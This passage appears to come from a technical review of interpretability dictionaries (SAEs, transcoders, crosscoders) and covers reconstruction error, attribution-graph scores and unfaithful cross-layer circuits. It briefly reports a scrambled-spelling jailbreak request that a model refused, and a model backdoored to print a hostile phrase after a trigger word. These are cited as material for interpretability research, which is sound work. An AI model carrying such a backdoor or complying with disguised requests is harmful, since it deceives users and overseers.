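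The effect of architecture alone is unknown, because none of these experiments compares an SAE with a transcoder or crosscoder under the same training method. Differences in size and training confound the comparison between the TopK cross-layer transcoders, which have 3 per cent dead latents, and the 34-million-latent SAE, which had 64.7 per cent. The SAE was far larger, and the transcoders use an auxiliary loss that was designed for SAEs. Architecture may still have an indirect effect, since transcoders can't benefit as SAEs do from starting with the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other.

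On current evidence, the training method is the most likely cause of the large differences between CLTs. To test this, researchers could train a TopK SAE and a TopK transcoder on the same MLP output, each with and without the auxiliary loss, and repeat the experiment with several JumpReLU schedules.

They would also need to check what the revived latents do. A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in 8.2 million tokens, and the auxiliary loss of Zhuo and colleagues uses that same window to decide which latents to revive. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* achieves a dead rate of zero by making every latent fire in every batch, but this doesn't guarantee that the latents are useful. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, many latents that matched no neuron had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. Removing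 the revived latents and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises would show whether revival had added anything to the dictionary.

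## The part of the computation that transcoders leave unexplained

A dictionary reconstructs its target imperfectly even when all its latents are live. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, and the most accurate left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Researchers have looked closely at what this missing part consists of in SAEs, but in transcoders they have mostly measured its size and how much it interferes with tracing circuits.

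### What sparse autoencoders miss

Wider SAEs have lower error, but Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. They suspected that activations contain some denser structure that sparse latents can't capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors themselves and tested how much of them a linear map could predict from the SAE's input. For an activation $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, they split the error into two parts:

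$$a - \hat a = Ba + n.$$

Linear regression gives the matrix $B$. The term $Ba$ is the linear error, and the remainder $n$ is the nonlinear error.

Suppose an activation is $(s, w)$ and the SAE has a latent only for the first coordinate. The SAE returns $(s, 0)$, and the error $(0, w)$ is entirely linear in the activation, because one fixed matrix maps the activation to the error on every token. Now suppose the SAE also has a latent for the second coordinate that fires only when $w$ is above 1. The error is then $(0, w)$ when $w$ is at most 1 and zero when $w$ is above 1. No single matrix gives the error in both cases, so some of the error is nonlinear.

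Engels and colleagues applied this split to public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The linear map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, with lower figures for wider and less sparse SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but shrinkage would make the linear error point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

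In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the variance however wide the SAE was, so nearly all the improvement from extra width came from reducing the linear error. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Extrapolating from the middle layers, Engels and colleagues expect even a very wide SAE to keep its nonlinear error and some of its linear error.

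They think the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a wider SAE would learn than the linear error does. To test this, they trained one new SAE on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The differences were modest. The nonlinear-error SAE left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear-error SAE, and its latents scored about 5 points lower on interpretability. Both parts of the error affect the language model's performance, since restoring either one recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

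The nonlinear error of an SAE is the part of its output $\hat a$ that is not a linear function of its input $a$, with the sign reversed. A linear map can predict $a$ perfectly from $a$, so any part of the error $a - \hat a$ that linear regression fails to predict must come from $\hat a$. The nonlinear error is therefore also narrower than the term "dark matter" suggests. It could reflect dense structure in the model or how the encoder chooses latents. Engels and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the encoder with a slower search for good latents on each token. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause.

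### What a linear map recovers in a transcoder

We would learn more from applying the same split to a transcoder. An MLP's output is not a linear function of its input, so a transcoder's nonlinear error would include nonlinear computation that the latents missed or got wrong. In a limited search, we found no one who has applied this split to transcoders. The nearest evidence comes from skip transcoders, which learn a linear map from input to output alongside the latents.

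The table gives the percentage of variance that Paulo and colleagues' SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders explain in Pythia 160M. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much less variance the skip transcoder leaves unexplained than the plain transcoder.

| Layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Reduction in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 24% |
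| 4 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 51% |
| 6 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 86.5 | 39% |
| 8 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 90.3 | 34% |
| 10 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 28% |

Plain transcoders explain 2 to 3 points less than SAEs in each of these layers. The gap is small given that transcoders have the harder task, but it means that predicting the MLP instead of reconstructing its output does not reduce dark matter here. Skip transcoders explain more than SAEs, and they differ from plain transcoders only in having a linear map, so the gain comes from the map. The model's prediction loss also rises most with the plain transcoder and least with the skip transcoder in all five layers.

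The gap looks much bigger on Gemma 2 2B, where SAEs explain 17 to 22 per cent of the variance and skip transcoders explain 67 to 82 per cent. Without plain transcoders for Gemma, there is no way to tell how much of that gap comes from the skip transcoders' linear map. The SAEs may also have trained badly, since they explain so little.

The Pythia figures suggest that a linear map from a plain transcoder's input could recover at most roughly a quarter to a half of its error, depending on the layer, and that the rest is nonlinear. This is because adding such a map to a finished transcoder would produce a skip transcoder, and one trained from the start should do at least as well. The estimate assumes that training came close to the best possible skip transcoder.

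### Does the linear map explain anything?

A skip connection doesn't prevent anyone from tracing a circuit. If one MLP block lies between latent $j$, which writes $d_j$, and latent $i$, which reads $e_i$, its skip matrix adds a second term to the direct contribution of $j$ to $i$:

$$z_j\, e_i \cdot (d_j + W_{\text{skip}}\,d_j).$$

Like the first term, the second depends only on the weights and $z_j$. We can therefore calculate how much influence passed through the skip matrix and which earlier latents it came from. Paulo and colleagues similarly say that the skip connection is unlikely to impede circuit discovery.

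The matrix's effect on that influence is less clear. If ten blocks separate two latents, and the signal can pass through or bypass each one, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ linear routes between them. Their sum is easy to compute but may have no simple meaning. Paulo and colleagues suggest analysing the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which breaks it into independent input and output directions, but leave this to future work. Those directions may not be interpretable, because training does not make them sparse.

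$W_{\text{skip}}$ may hide computation that needs interpreting, even though it applies the same linear map to every token. It is not necessarily the linear part of what the MLP does, because it is trained to leave as little as possible for a few dozen latents to predict. If a neuron is active on 95 per cent of tokens, a linear map can approximate it closely, and no latent has to represent it. The 5 per cent of tokens where the neuron is inactive may be the cases a researcher cares about.

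A skip transcoder's linear map accounts for some of the output, but it moves part of the computation into a dense term that nobody has interpreted. Published figures give only the total explained variance, so they don't show how much the map explains alone or how much the latents improve when they no longer have to approximate it. Comparisons of dark matter would be clearer if researchers reported explained variance both with and without the map.

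### Error nodes and the two graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace the computation behind particular answers, so they had to deal with reconstruction error. They first replaced every MLP in a model with the CLT's predictions and ran the resulting replacement model on its own, with attention working as usual. Errors in early layers then changed the inputs to later ones. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

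A local replacement model for studying a single prompt fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and includes error nodes that add back exactly what the cross-layer transcoder missed at each layer and token. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace them back further.

With these corrections, the local model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however bad the CLT is. Even a CLT with no latents would give the same output, because the error nodes would supply everything it left out. The replacement and completeness scores therefore measure how much of the graph's influence passes through latents rather than error nodes.

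Both scores start from the direct effect of each node on each later node. Zhuo and colleagues take absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If $\hat A$ is the resulting matrix, then $B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots$ adds up the influence along paths of every length. For an output $t$ and the set $E$ of prompt tokens,

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

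Here $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that does not come from error nodes. The completeness sums run over the latents and the output, which has a weight of one. The replacement score counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output, not those that start at an error node, while the completeness score gives credit for each node separately.

An example graph has one prompt token, one error node, two latents $A$ and $B$, and an output. The token raises $A$'s pre-activation by 4, and the error node lowers it by 2. By absolute value, the token accounts for 4/6 of $A$'s input and the error node for 2/6. $A$ is the only input to $B$, and $B$ is the only input to the output, so the error node also accounts for a third of the influence on the output.

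The replacement score is 2/3, or 0.67. The completeness score is the equally weighted average of $A$ (2/3), $B$ (1) and the output (1), which is 8/9, or 0.89. The next table shows what happens if errors enter the same chain elsewhere.

| Where errors supply a third of the input | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent $A$ only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| The output only | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Latent $A$, latent $B$ and the output | 0.30 | 0.67 |

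A graph can therefore have a completeness score of 0.89 even when a third of the influence has no known origin. Adding more latents to the chain, each fully explained by the one before, would bring completeness closer to 1 without changing the replacement score. When errors enter at every step, the replacement score falls much faster because the losses multiply.

In an example that Ameisen and colleagues give for one prompt, the CLT graph and the graph from per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length helps to explain the difference in replacement scores. CLT graphs tend to have shorter paths, which leave fewer places for errors to enter. If each node loses a fifth of its input to errors, a path through two nodes keeps 64 per cent of its influence and a path through four keeps 41 per cent.

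### What the scores leave out

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and an average L0 of 88 for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the 18-layer model. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 per cent and an L0 of 235. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. Larger CLTs also had better graph scores, with diminishing returns.

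Neither graph score accounts for the fixed attention patterns, which Ameisen and colleagues consider one of the main limitations of their method. In one example, a prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In another example, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. The graph leaves out influence on attention patterns, so the scores don't count this omission as an error, and even a graph with perfect scores could lack the main step.

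Dark matter is also a bigger problem on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Average scores on ordinary text may therefore overstate how well transcoders explain the computation on jailbreaks and other unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers want to understand.

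Pruning a graph to make it readable leaves still more of the computation unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The score counts the influence of removed nodes as error.

### Reconstruction and circuits in Qwen3-8B

Zhuo and colleagues published more detailed figures for Qwen3-8B-Base. They averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts, excluding prompts where the next word was easy to guess.

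| CLT | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

FVU varies widely between layers, which the average does not show. With ten latents in every layer, it is about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers but more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK, which lets the CLT move latents between layers, lowers FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 points in those five layers and does worse than the fixed allocation in the last nine layers of the model. These CLTs still reconstruct the middle of the model worst, and much of the interesting computation may happen there.

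Adding latents reduces the unexplained part, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU falls by about 11 per cent of its value when the dictionary doubles in width, and by about 9 per cent when the number of active latents doubles. If the first trend continued, halving the FVU would take about 75 times as many latents, or roughly 2.5 million per layer. They tested widths only from 8,192 to 32,768, which is too narrow a range to show whether the error levels off as it does in SAEs.

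Wider dictionaries also have a drawback. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no CLT latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. A smaller dictionary might have more general latents, but would explain less of the computation.

Lower FVU does not reliably produce better circuits in these results. Cross-Layer TopK has the best FVU and the best replacement score, but JumpReLU has the worst FVU and the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's score to its 452 active latents, which provide more paths for influence around error nodes. That may be right, but BatchTopK matches Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with fewer active latents and a higher FVU. The differences are small and have no error bars, so the ranking below first place may not mean much.

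Draye and colleagues reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70 to 80 per cent of the variance explained. The CLTs on Qwen explain a similar share, so FVU can't account for their lower graph scores. Qwen's greater depth (36 layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 and 16 in Llama) might contribute, as might Zhuo and colleagues' removal of the easy prompts. Draye and colleagues regard reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, but when they trained a CLT to improve the score directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

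### If the model still behaves the same

One might argue that low FVU is the wrong goal, because later layers may ignore much of the variance in an MLP's output. A transcoder whose errors fall only in the ignored part would still be a good guide to the model. Some results from Paulo and colleagues seem to support this. In their layer-by-layer tests, no dictionary raised the model's prediction loss by more than 2.1 per cent, however little variance it explained. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE explained only 16.5 per cent of the variance but raised the loss by 1.1 per cent.

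However, replacing a single MLP is an easy test, because the residual stream still carries everything the other blocks wrote. Paulo and colleagues do not report how much the loss would rise if the block's output were set to zero. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a small increase means that the SAE kept what mattered or that the block mattered little. Engels and colleagues tested whether the missing variance was harmless in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and found that the damage was roughly proportional to the size of the error.

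Replacing every MLP is harder. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested CLTs on two versions of the image model CLIP, which represents an image as a set of patches plus one summary token that the classifier uses. The CLTs explained between 85 and 95 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. In the smaller-patch version, replacing all 12 MLPs for all tokens lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from 84.3 per cent to between 70.8 and 83.1, depending on the sparsity rule. The best of these CLTs left 5 per cent of the variance unexplained and the worst left 9 per cent, so a few points of FVU made a large difference to accuracy once errors could build up.

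FVU did not fully predict the loss of accuracy there either. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, JumpReLU and TopK CLTs both explained 93.7 per cent of the variance, but full replacement reduced accuracy by 3.5 points with JumpReLU and 7.2 with TopK. In the larger-patch version of CLIP, full replacement with CLTs reduced accuracy slightly more than full replacement with ordinary transcoders on all three datasets.

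Accuracy stayed close to the original in the paper's less demanding tests, where the CLTs replaced only the last few layers or only the MLP outputs for the summary token. In the second case, the original MLPs still process every image patch, and attention can carry their results to the summary token.

Full replacement can work better in other kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, without error corrections, and getting qualitatively the same images on 512 prompts. Qualitative similarity is a looser standard than choosing the same next token, but the result is evidence that reconstruction errors don't always accumulate until the model fails.

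Researchers can also train transcoders to match the model's output probabilities instead of each MLP's output, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes. The paper proposes testing these transcoders in three ways: replacing one MLP, replacing all of them while each transcoder still reads the original model's activations, and replacing all of them while errors pass from layer to layer. A transcoder that copied each MLP's computation exactly would do equally well on all three tests. One that only preserved the final answer might rely on later transcoders to correct earlier ones' mistakes, and would then do worse when used alone.

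Researchers use circuit-tracing graphs to predict the effects of changes inside the model, so a replacement model has to do more than preserve behaviour on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects, and clearly worse at predicting their size.

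## Latents that span several layers

Researchers built crosscoders and CLTs partly so that one latent could replace the near-duplicates that separate per-layer dictionaries learn when a concept persists across layers. In practice, some duplicates remain. Letting a latent write to several layers also makes a new error possible, in which a CLT reproduces the model's outputs exactly but computes them through different steps than the model uses.

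### Why separate dictionaries repeat themselves

The simplest cause is that a feature one layer writes to the residual stream usually stays readable in later layers, so an SAE at each of those layers needs a latent for it. The hypothetical circuit from Lindsey and colleagues therefore takes 13 SAE latents to represent three features, two of which are present at five layers and the third at three. Most of the arrows in that circuit just connect a feature to itself one layer later.

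Duplicates also arise from cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute one feature together. For example, layer 5 might add 1.2 of the 2 units a feature needs along some direction and layer 6 the other 0.8, both using information available before layer 5. The two MLP blocks then behave like one block of twice the width. Separate transcoders need a latent in each layer, and neither latent accounts for the whole feature. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent that reads at layer 5 can write both parts.

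If layer 6 instead used what layer 5 had just written, the model would be computing in two steps, and a single latent for both layers would hide one of them. A CLT latent with decoders at layers 5 and 6 could describe either case, so we can't tell from its decoder norms which one applies.

### What a shared dictionary saves

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of their model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They used the same L1 coefficient for both and normalised each layer separately so that all layers counted about equally. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which shows that the layers share a lot of structure.

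The crosscoder used compute less efficiently than the SAEs. Each of its latents has encoder and decoder weights at all 18 layers, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with as many latents each. At large budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder's biggest advantage was in the trade-off between error and L0 across the whole model. A concept that is active at every layer counts once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs. This count makes sense for circuit tracing, where every active latent becomes a node, but it favours the crosscoder even when no single layer has become simpler to describe. In theory, researchers could get the same reduction in L0 by clustering SAE latents that fire together. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, because separately trained SAEs differ at random.

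Most crosscoder latents had their largest decoder norm at one layer and faded gradually on either side, often over most of the model. Their directions were more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder to read the input of one MLP block and reconstruct both that input and the block's output. Some latents mattered on only one side of the block. For those that mattered on both, the input and output directions were only weakly related. MLP blocks thus seem to pass on many features with the same meaning but a new direction, which may explain the drift. Comparing directions would therefore miss some duplicates.

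Restricting what each latent can read or write reduces the benefit. Weakly causal crosscoders, whose latents each read only one layer, used dictionary size three to four times less efficiently. When each latent was limited to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss fell steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no small window captured most of the benefit.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared several architectures using the same codebase, the same training tokens and five random seeds. They multiplied the decoder directions at one layer by the encoder directions at the next to get the coupling between latents, meaning how strongly each latent could drive each latent one layer later. They then measured the share of a latent's total coupling that goes to its five strongest targets. On GPT-2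 small, this share was 24.5 per cent for TopK SAEs, 26.8 for transcoders, 31.5 for CLTs and 34.5 for crosscoders.

A higher share makes a latent easier to follow through the model. However, the original SAE without TopK scored 20.6 per cent, so changing the sparsity rule helped more than changing from a TopK SAE to a transcoder. The crosscoder's score may also be partly due to its design, since a latent can be its own strongest target at the next layer.

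Kaneko and colleagues also tested a dictionary that uses the same encoder weights at every layer. It had the lowest score, 18.5 per cent, and preserved the model's output worst. This fits the drift that Lindsey and colleagues found, because a fixed encoder direction can't follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer.

The saving also appears in attribution graphs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, found that CLT graphs needed fewer latents than transcoder graphs to account for the same share of the influence on an answer. The paper illustrates this with a single prompt.

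### Do crosscoder latents use several layers?

Decoder norms show where a latent writes, but they don't show which layers make it fire. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. For a given latent, let $N_\ell$ be the length of its decoder vector at layer $\ell$. Let $S_\ell$ be the average relative change in its activation when the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$ is set to zero. The two measures are

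$$\text{norm coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell}, \qquad \text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

Norm coherence and functional coherence both range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers matter equally. A latent with equally long decoder vectors at eight layers has a norm coherence of 8. If removing one layer lowers its activation by 80 per cent and removing any of the other seven lowers it by 10 per cent, its functional coherence is $(0.8 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.8$, or about 1.9.

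Real crosscoders look much like this example. Demou and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token on eight middle layers of four language models. On Pythia 410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was about 2.

They proposed two changes. One builds every latent's weights from a small set of components shared by all layers. The other randomly zeroes the crosscoder's input from each layer during training, with a probability of 5 per cent, but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer. Functional coherence roughly doubled with both changes, but sharing components alone had no effect on it. In the resulting dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a latent for digits had 1.0.

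A feature that persists unchanged through eight layers can be read from any one of them. A latent could read it once and reconstruct it in all eight, which is the merging that researchers want. Low functional coherence is therefore not necessarily a failure to learn cross-layer features, although Demou and colleagues regard it as one. CLT latents would always score 1 on functional coherence because they read only one layer. A low score is a more serious problem for features that several layers build together, since a single layer may hold only part of the evidence.

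Their own results also suggest that functional coherence is not what makes a latent useful. They tested how well the best single latent detects the right class in six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a news article's topic. The table gives the average F1 score in per cent.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and random removal |
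|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Sharing components gave the best score on every model, although functional coherence stayed at about 2 on Pythia 410M. Random removal raised coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. A language model judge found far more latents with a meaningful concept in the dictionaries with both changes than in standard crosscoders (3,319 compared with 405 on Gemma). The judge's comparison did not include shared components alone, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Each figure comes from a single training run.

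The standard crosscoder did worse than the SAE on three of the four models. This seems to conflict with the results of Lindsey and colleagues, but the two comparisons allotted latents differently. Demou and colleagues gave the crosscoder the same settings as an SAE, so its 64 active latents had to cover eight layers instead of one. Lindsey and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same total number of latents, which favors crosscoders.

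### Duplicates that remain

Training multi-layer dictionaries from random weights takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs and transcoders they had already trained on single layers. They had used Matryoshka training, which places the most broadly useful latents at the start of each dictionary, and at first they joined the initial parts of the single-layer dictionaries together. The result contained duplicate latents, which came from different layers but represented roughly the same concept.

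To avoid this, they went through the layers in order, starting with the earliest. Whenever they chose a latent, they computed the dot product of its decoder direction with the encoder directions in each later dictionary, and excluded the later latent with the highest value from selection. This gave much better coverage of the model. The combined dictionary still had too many active latents, so they started with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 training steps.

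The method relies on the later layer reading a feature in roughly the same direction as the earlier layer wrote it. It could miss duplicates whose directions have changed between layers. It could also cross off a latent that is only a poor match, because the description gives no minimum similarity.

McDougall and colleagues report that a crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to these starting values throughout training. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already approximately right for the crosscoder. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents also stay close to their starting directions when those are random, so a lack of movement is weak evidence that a latent was right. If training moves latents so little, it may not merge duplicates present at the start, and the choice of starting latents becomes important.

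Crosscoders that start from random weights can also contain duplicates. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examined a crosscoder with only 1,536 latents, trained on a small story-writing model. The pairs of latents with the most similar directions were mostly near-duplicates that fired on the same tokens and had almost the same meaning.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a related kind of redundancy in CLTs. Most latents had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 had any effect on Gemma 2 2B and about 255 on Llama 3.2 1B. The paper's explanation is that other latents make up for the missing one, but some latents may simply not matter for the answer. Removing groups of latents would help to separate the two explanations, as it did in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of addition.

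### Reading latents one at a time

Even in a dictionary without duplicates, looking at each latent separately can be misleading. Suppose a neuron in the next MLP block fires only when its input exceeds 1, and two active latents each contribute 0.6. The neuron fires only because both latents are active, so a description of each latent's effect on its own would omit this.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measures how common this is, starting from the idea of a compact proof. Anyone can prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove a good bound with less computation. The paper tries to build such a proof by pretending that each neuron responds only to the latent that contributes most to it. The contributions of all the other latents then become an error term. For latent $j$ and neuron $k$, this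 error is proportional to

$$\lVert w^{\text{out}}_k \rVert \;\big|\, z_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot d_j) \,\big|,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ are the neuron's input and output weights. The absolute value on the right is the size of the latent's contribution to the neuron's input. The length on the left is how strongly the neuron affects the residual stream.

The crosscoder covered 17 points in the 33-million-parameter story-writing model and had 20 active latents per token. On average, the latent that contributed most to a neuron supplied about 30 per cent of the total absolute contribution, compared with 5 per cent if all 20 had contributed equally. When the researchers kept only that latent for each neuron in the middle layer, they retained 10 per cent of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction.

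They then added a training penalty on all contributions except the largest. With a moderate penalty, the largest latent alone retained 63 per cent. Its share of the contributions could rise from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Even with a stronger penalty, the latents were about as easy to interpret as before. The interactions therefore come partly from how the crosscoder divides up the activations, not only from the language model. Stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse, though, and one of them halved how much of the original loss the full reconstruction recovered in that layer.

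These figures show that a list of crosscoder latents with good descriptions can leave out most of what an MLP block does with those latents. The missing part may include behaviour that matters for safety. In a version of the model trained to print a hostile phrase after a trigger word, the trigger caused unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder had never seen it in training. The paper does not measure SAEs, so the figures don't show whether crosscoders have more interactions than SAEs. They also don't give a useful proof for the whole model, because the errors accumulate over layers and become too large.

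### A circuit with a missing step

A CLT can also be wrong about the order of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a toy model whose circuit the researchers built by hand. The model has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It has two MLP layers. The first computes four intermediate values:

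$$m_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad m_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad m_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad m_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines them into the answer:

$$q = \text{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 - 1).$$

On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the two entries in each pair differ, so $m_1$ and $m_3$ are 1 and $q$ is 1. If the entries differ in only one pair, the intermediate values sum to 1 and $q$ is 0.

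The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Instead, first-layer latents wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. In the resulting circuit, the inputs cause both the intermediate values and the answer, but the intermediate values have no effect on the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, recovered the correct two-step circuit.

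Counting active latents shows why sparsity can favour the wrong circuit. The table compares three exact descriptions of the toy model, using counts calculated from the equations above.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Two steps, one latent per intermediate value | Two steps, one first-layer latent per input | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
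| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The 1.25 description copies the model, with two first-layer latents and one second-layer latent active when both pairs differ. The 1.00 description uses the spare latents as a lookup table. For example, a latent with value $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ fires only on $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and can write $m_1$ and $m_3$ together. A second-layer latent still has to write $q$. Per-layer transcoders can use either description.

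A CLT can also give the lookup latents another decoder, which writes $q$ into the second layer. The second-layer latent is then unnecessary, and average L0 falls to 0.75. Reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so an objective that rewards only accuracy and low L0 favors the description that omits a step.

The CLT that the researchers analysed in detail did not reach this minimum. It had eight live latents and an average L0 of 2, with one latent active when the answer was true and two or three when it was false. That is more than either two-step description needs. The table therefore shows why the incentive exists, but L0 alone can't explain why training led to this solution.

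The incentive also depends on how the penalty treats decoders. TopK counts only active latents, so a latent can write to more layers without raising the count. If the penalty instead uses the length of each latent's decoder vectors joined together, one latent that writes a unit vector to each of $N$ layers has a penalty of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate latents have a total penalty of $N$. For two layers, that is 1.41 compared with 2. Adding up the lengths layer by layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, would give a penalty of $N$ in both cases.

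This change may not be enough in practice. In an informal trial with CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. This may be because the usual CLT penalty levels off for strongly active latents, so an extra decoder adds almost nothing to it, however the lengths are combined. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

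### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

The two circuits agree on all 16 inputs, and a network with one hidden layer can compute this function. The one-step circuit is therefore enough to predict the toy model's answers on those inputs, but researchers also use circuits to predict what happens when they change something inside the model. Setting $m_1$ to zero on the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ changes the real model's answer from 1 to 0. The one-step circuit's answer stays at 1, because the latent that writes the answer reads the inputs directly.

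The circuits can also disagree on new inputs. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the real model computes $m_1 = 2$ and $q = 1$. The one-step description in the table gives the correct $m_1$ but gives 0 for $q$, because the CLT learned a lookup table for its training inputs instead of the rule the model applies.

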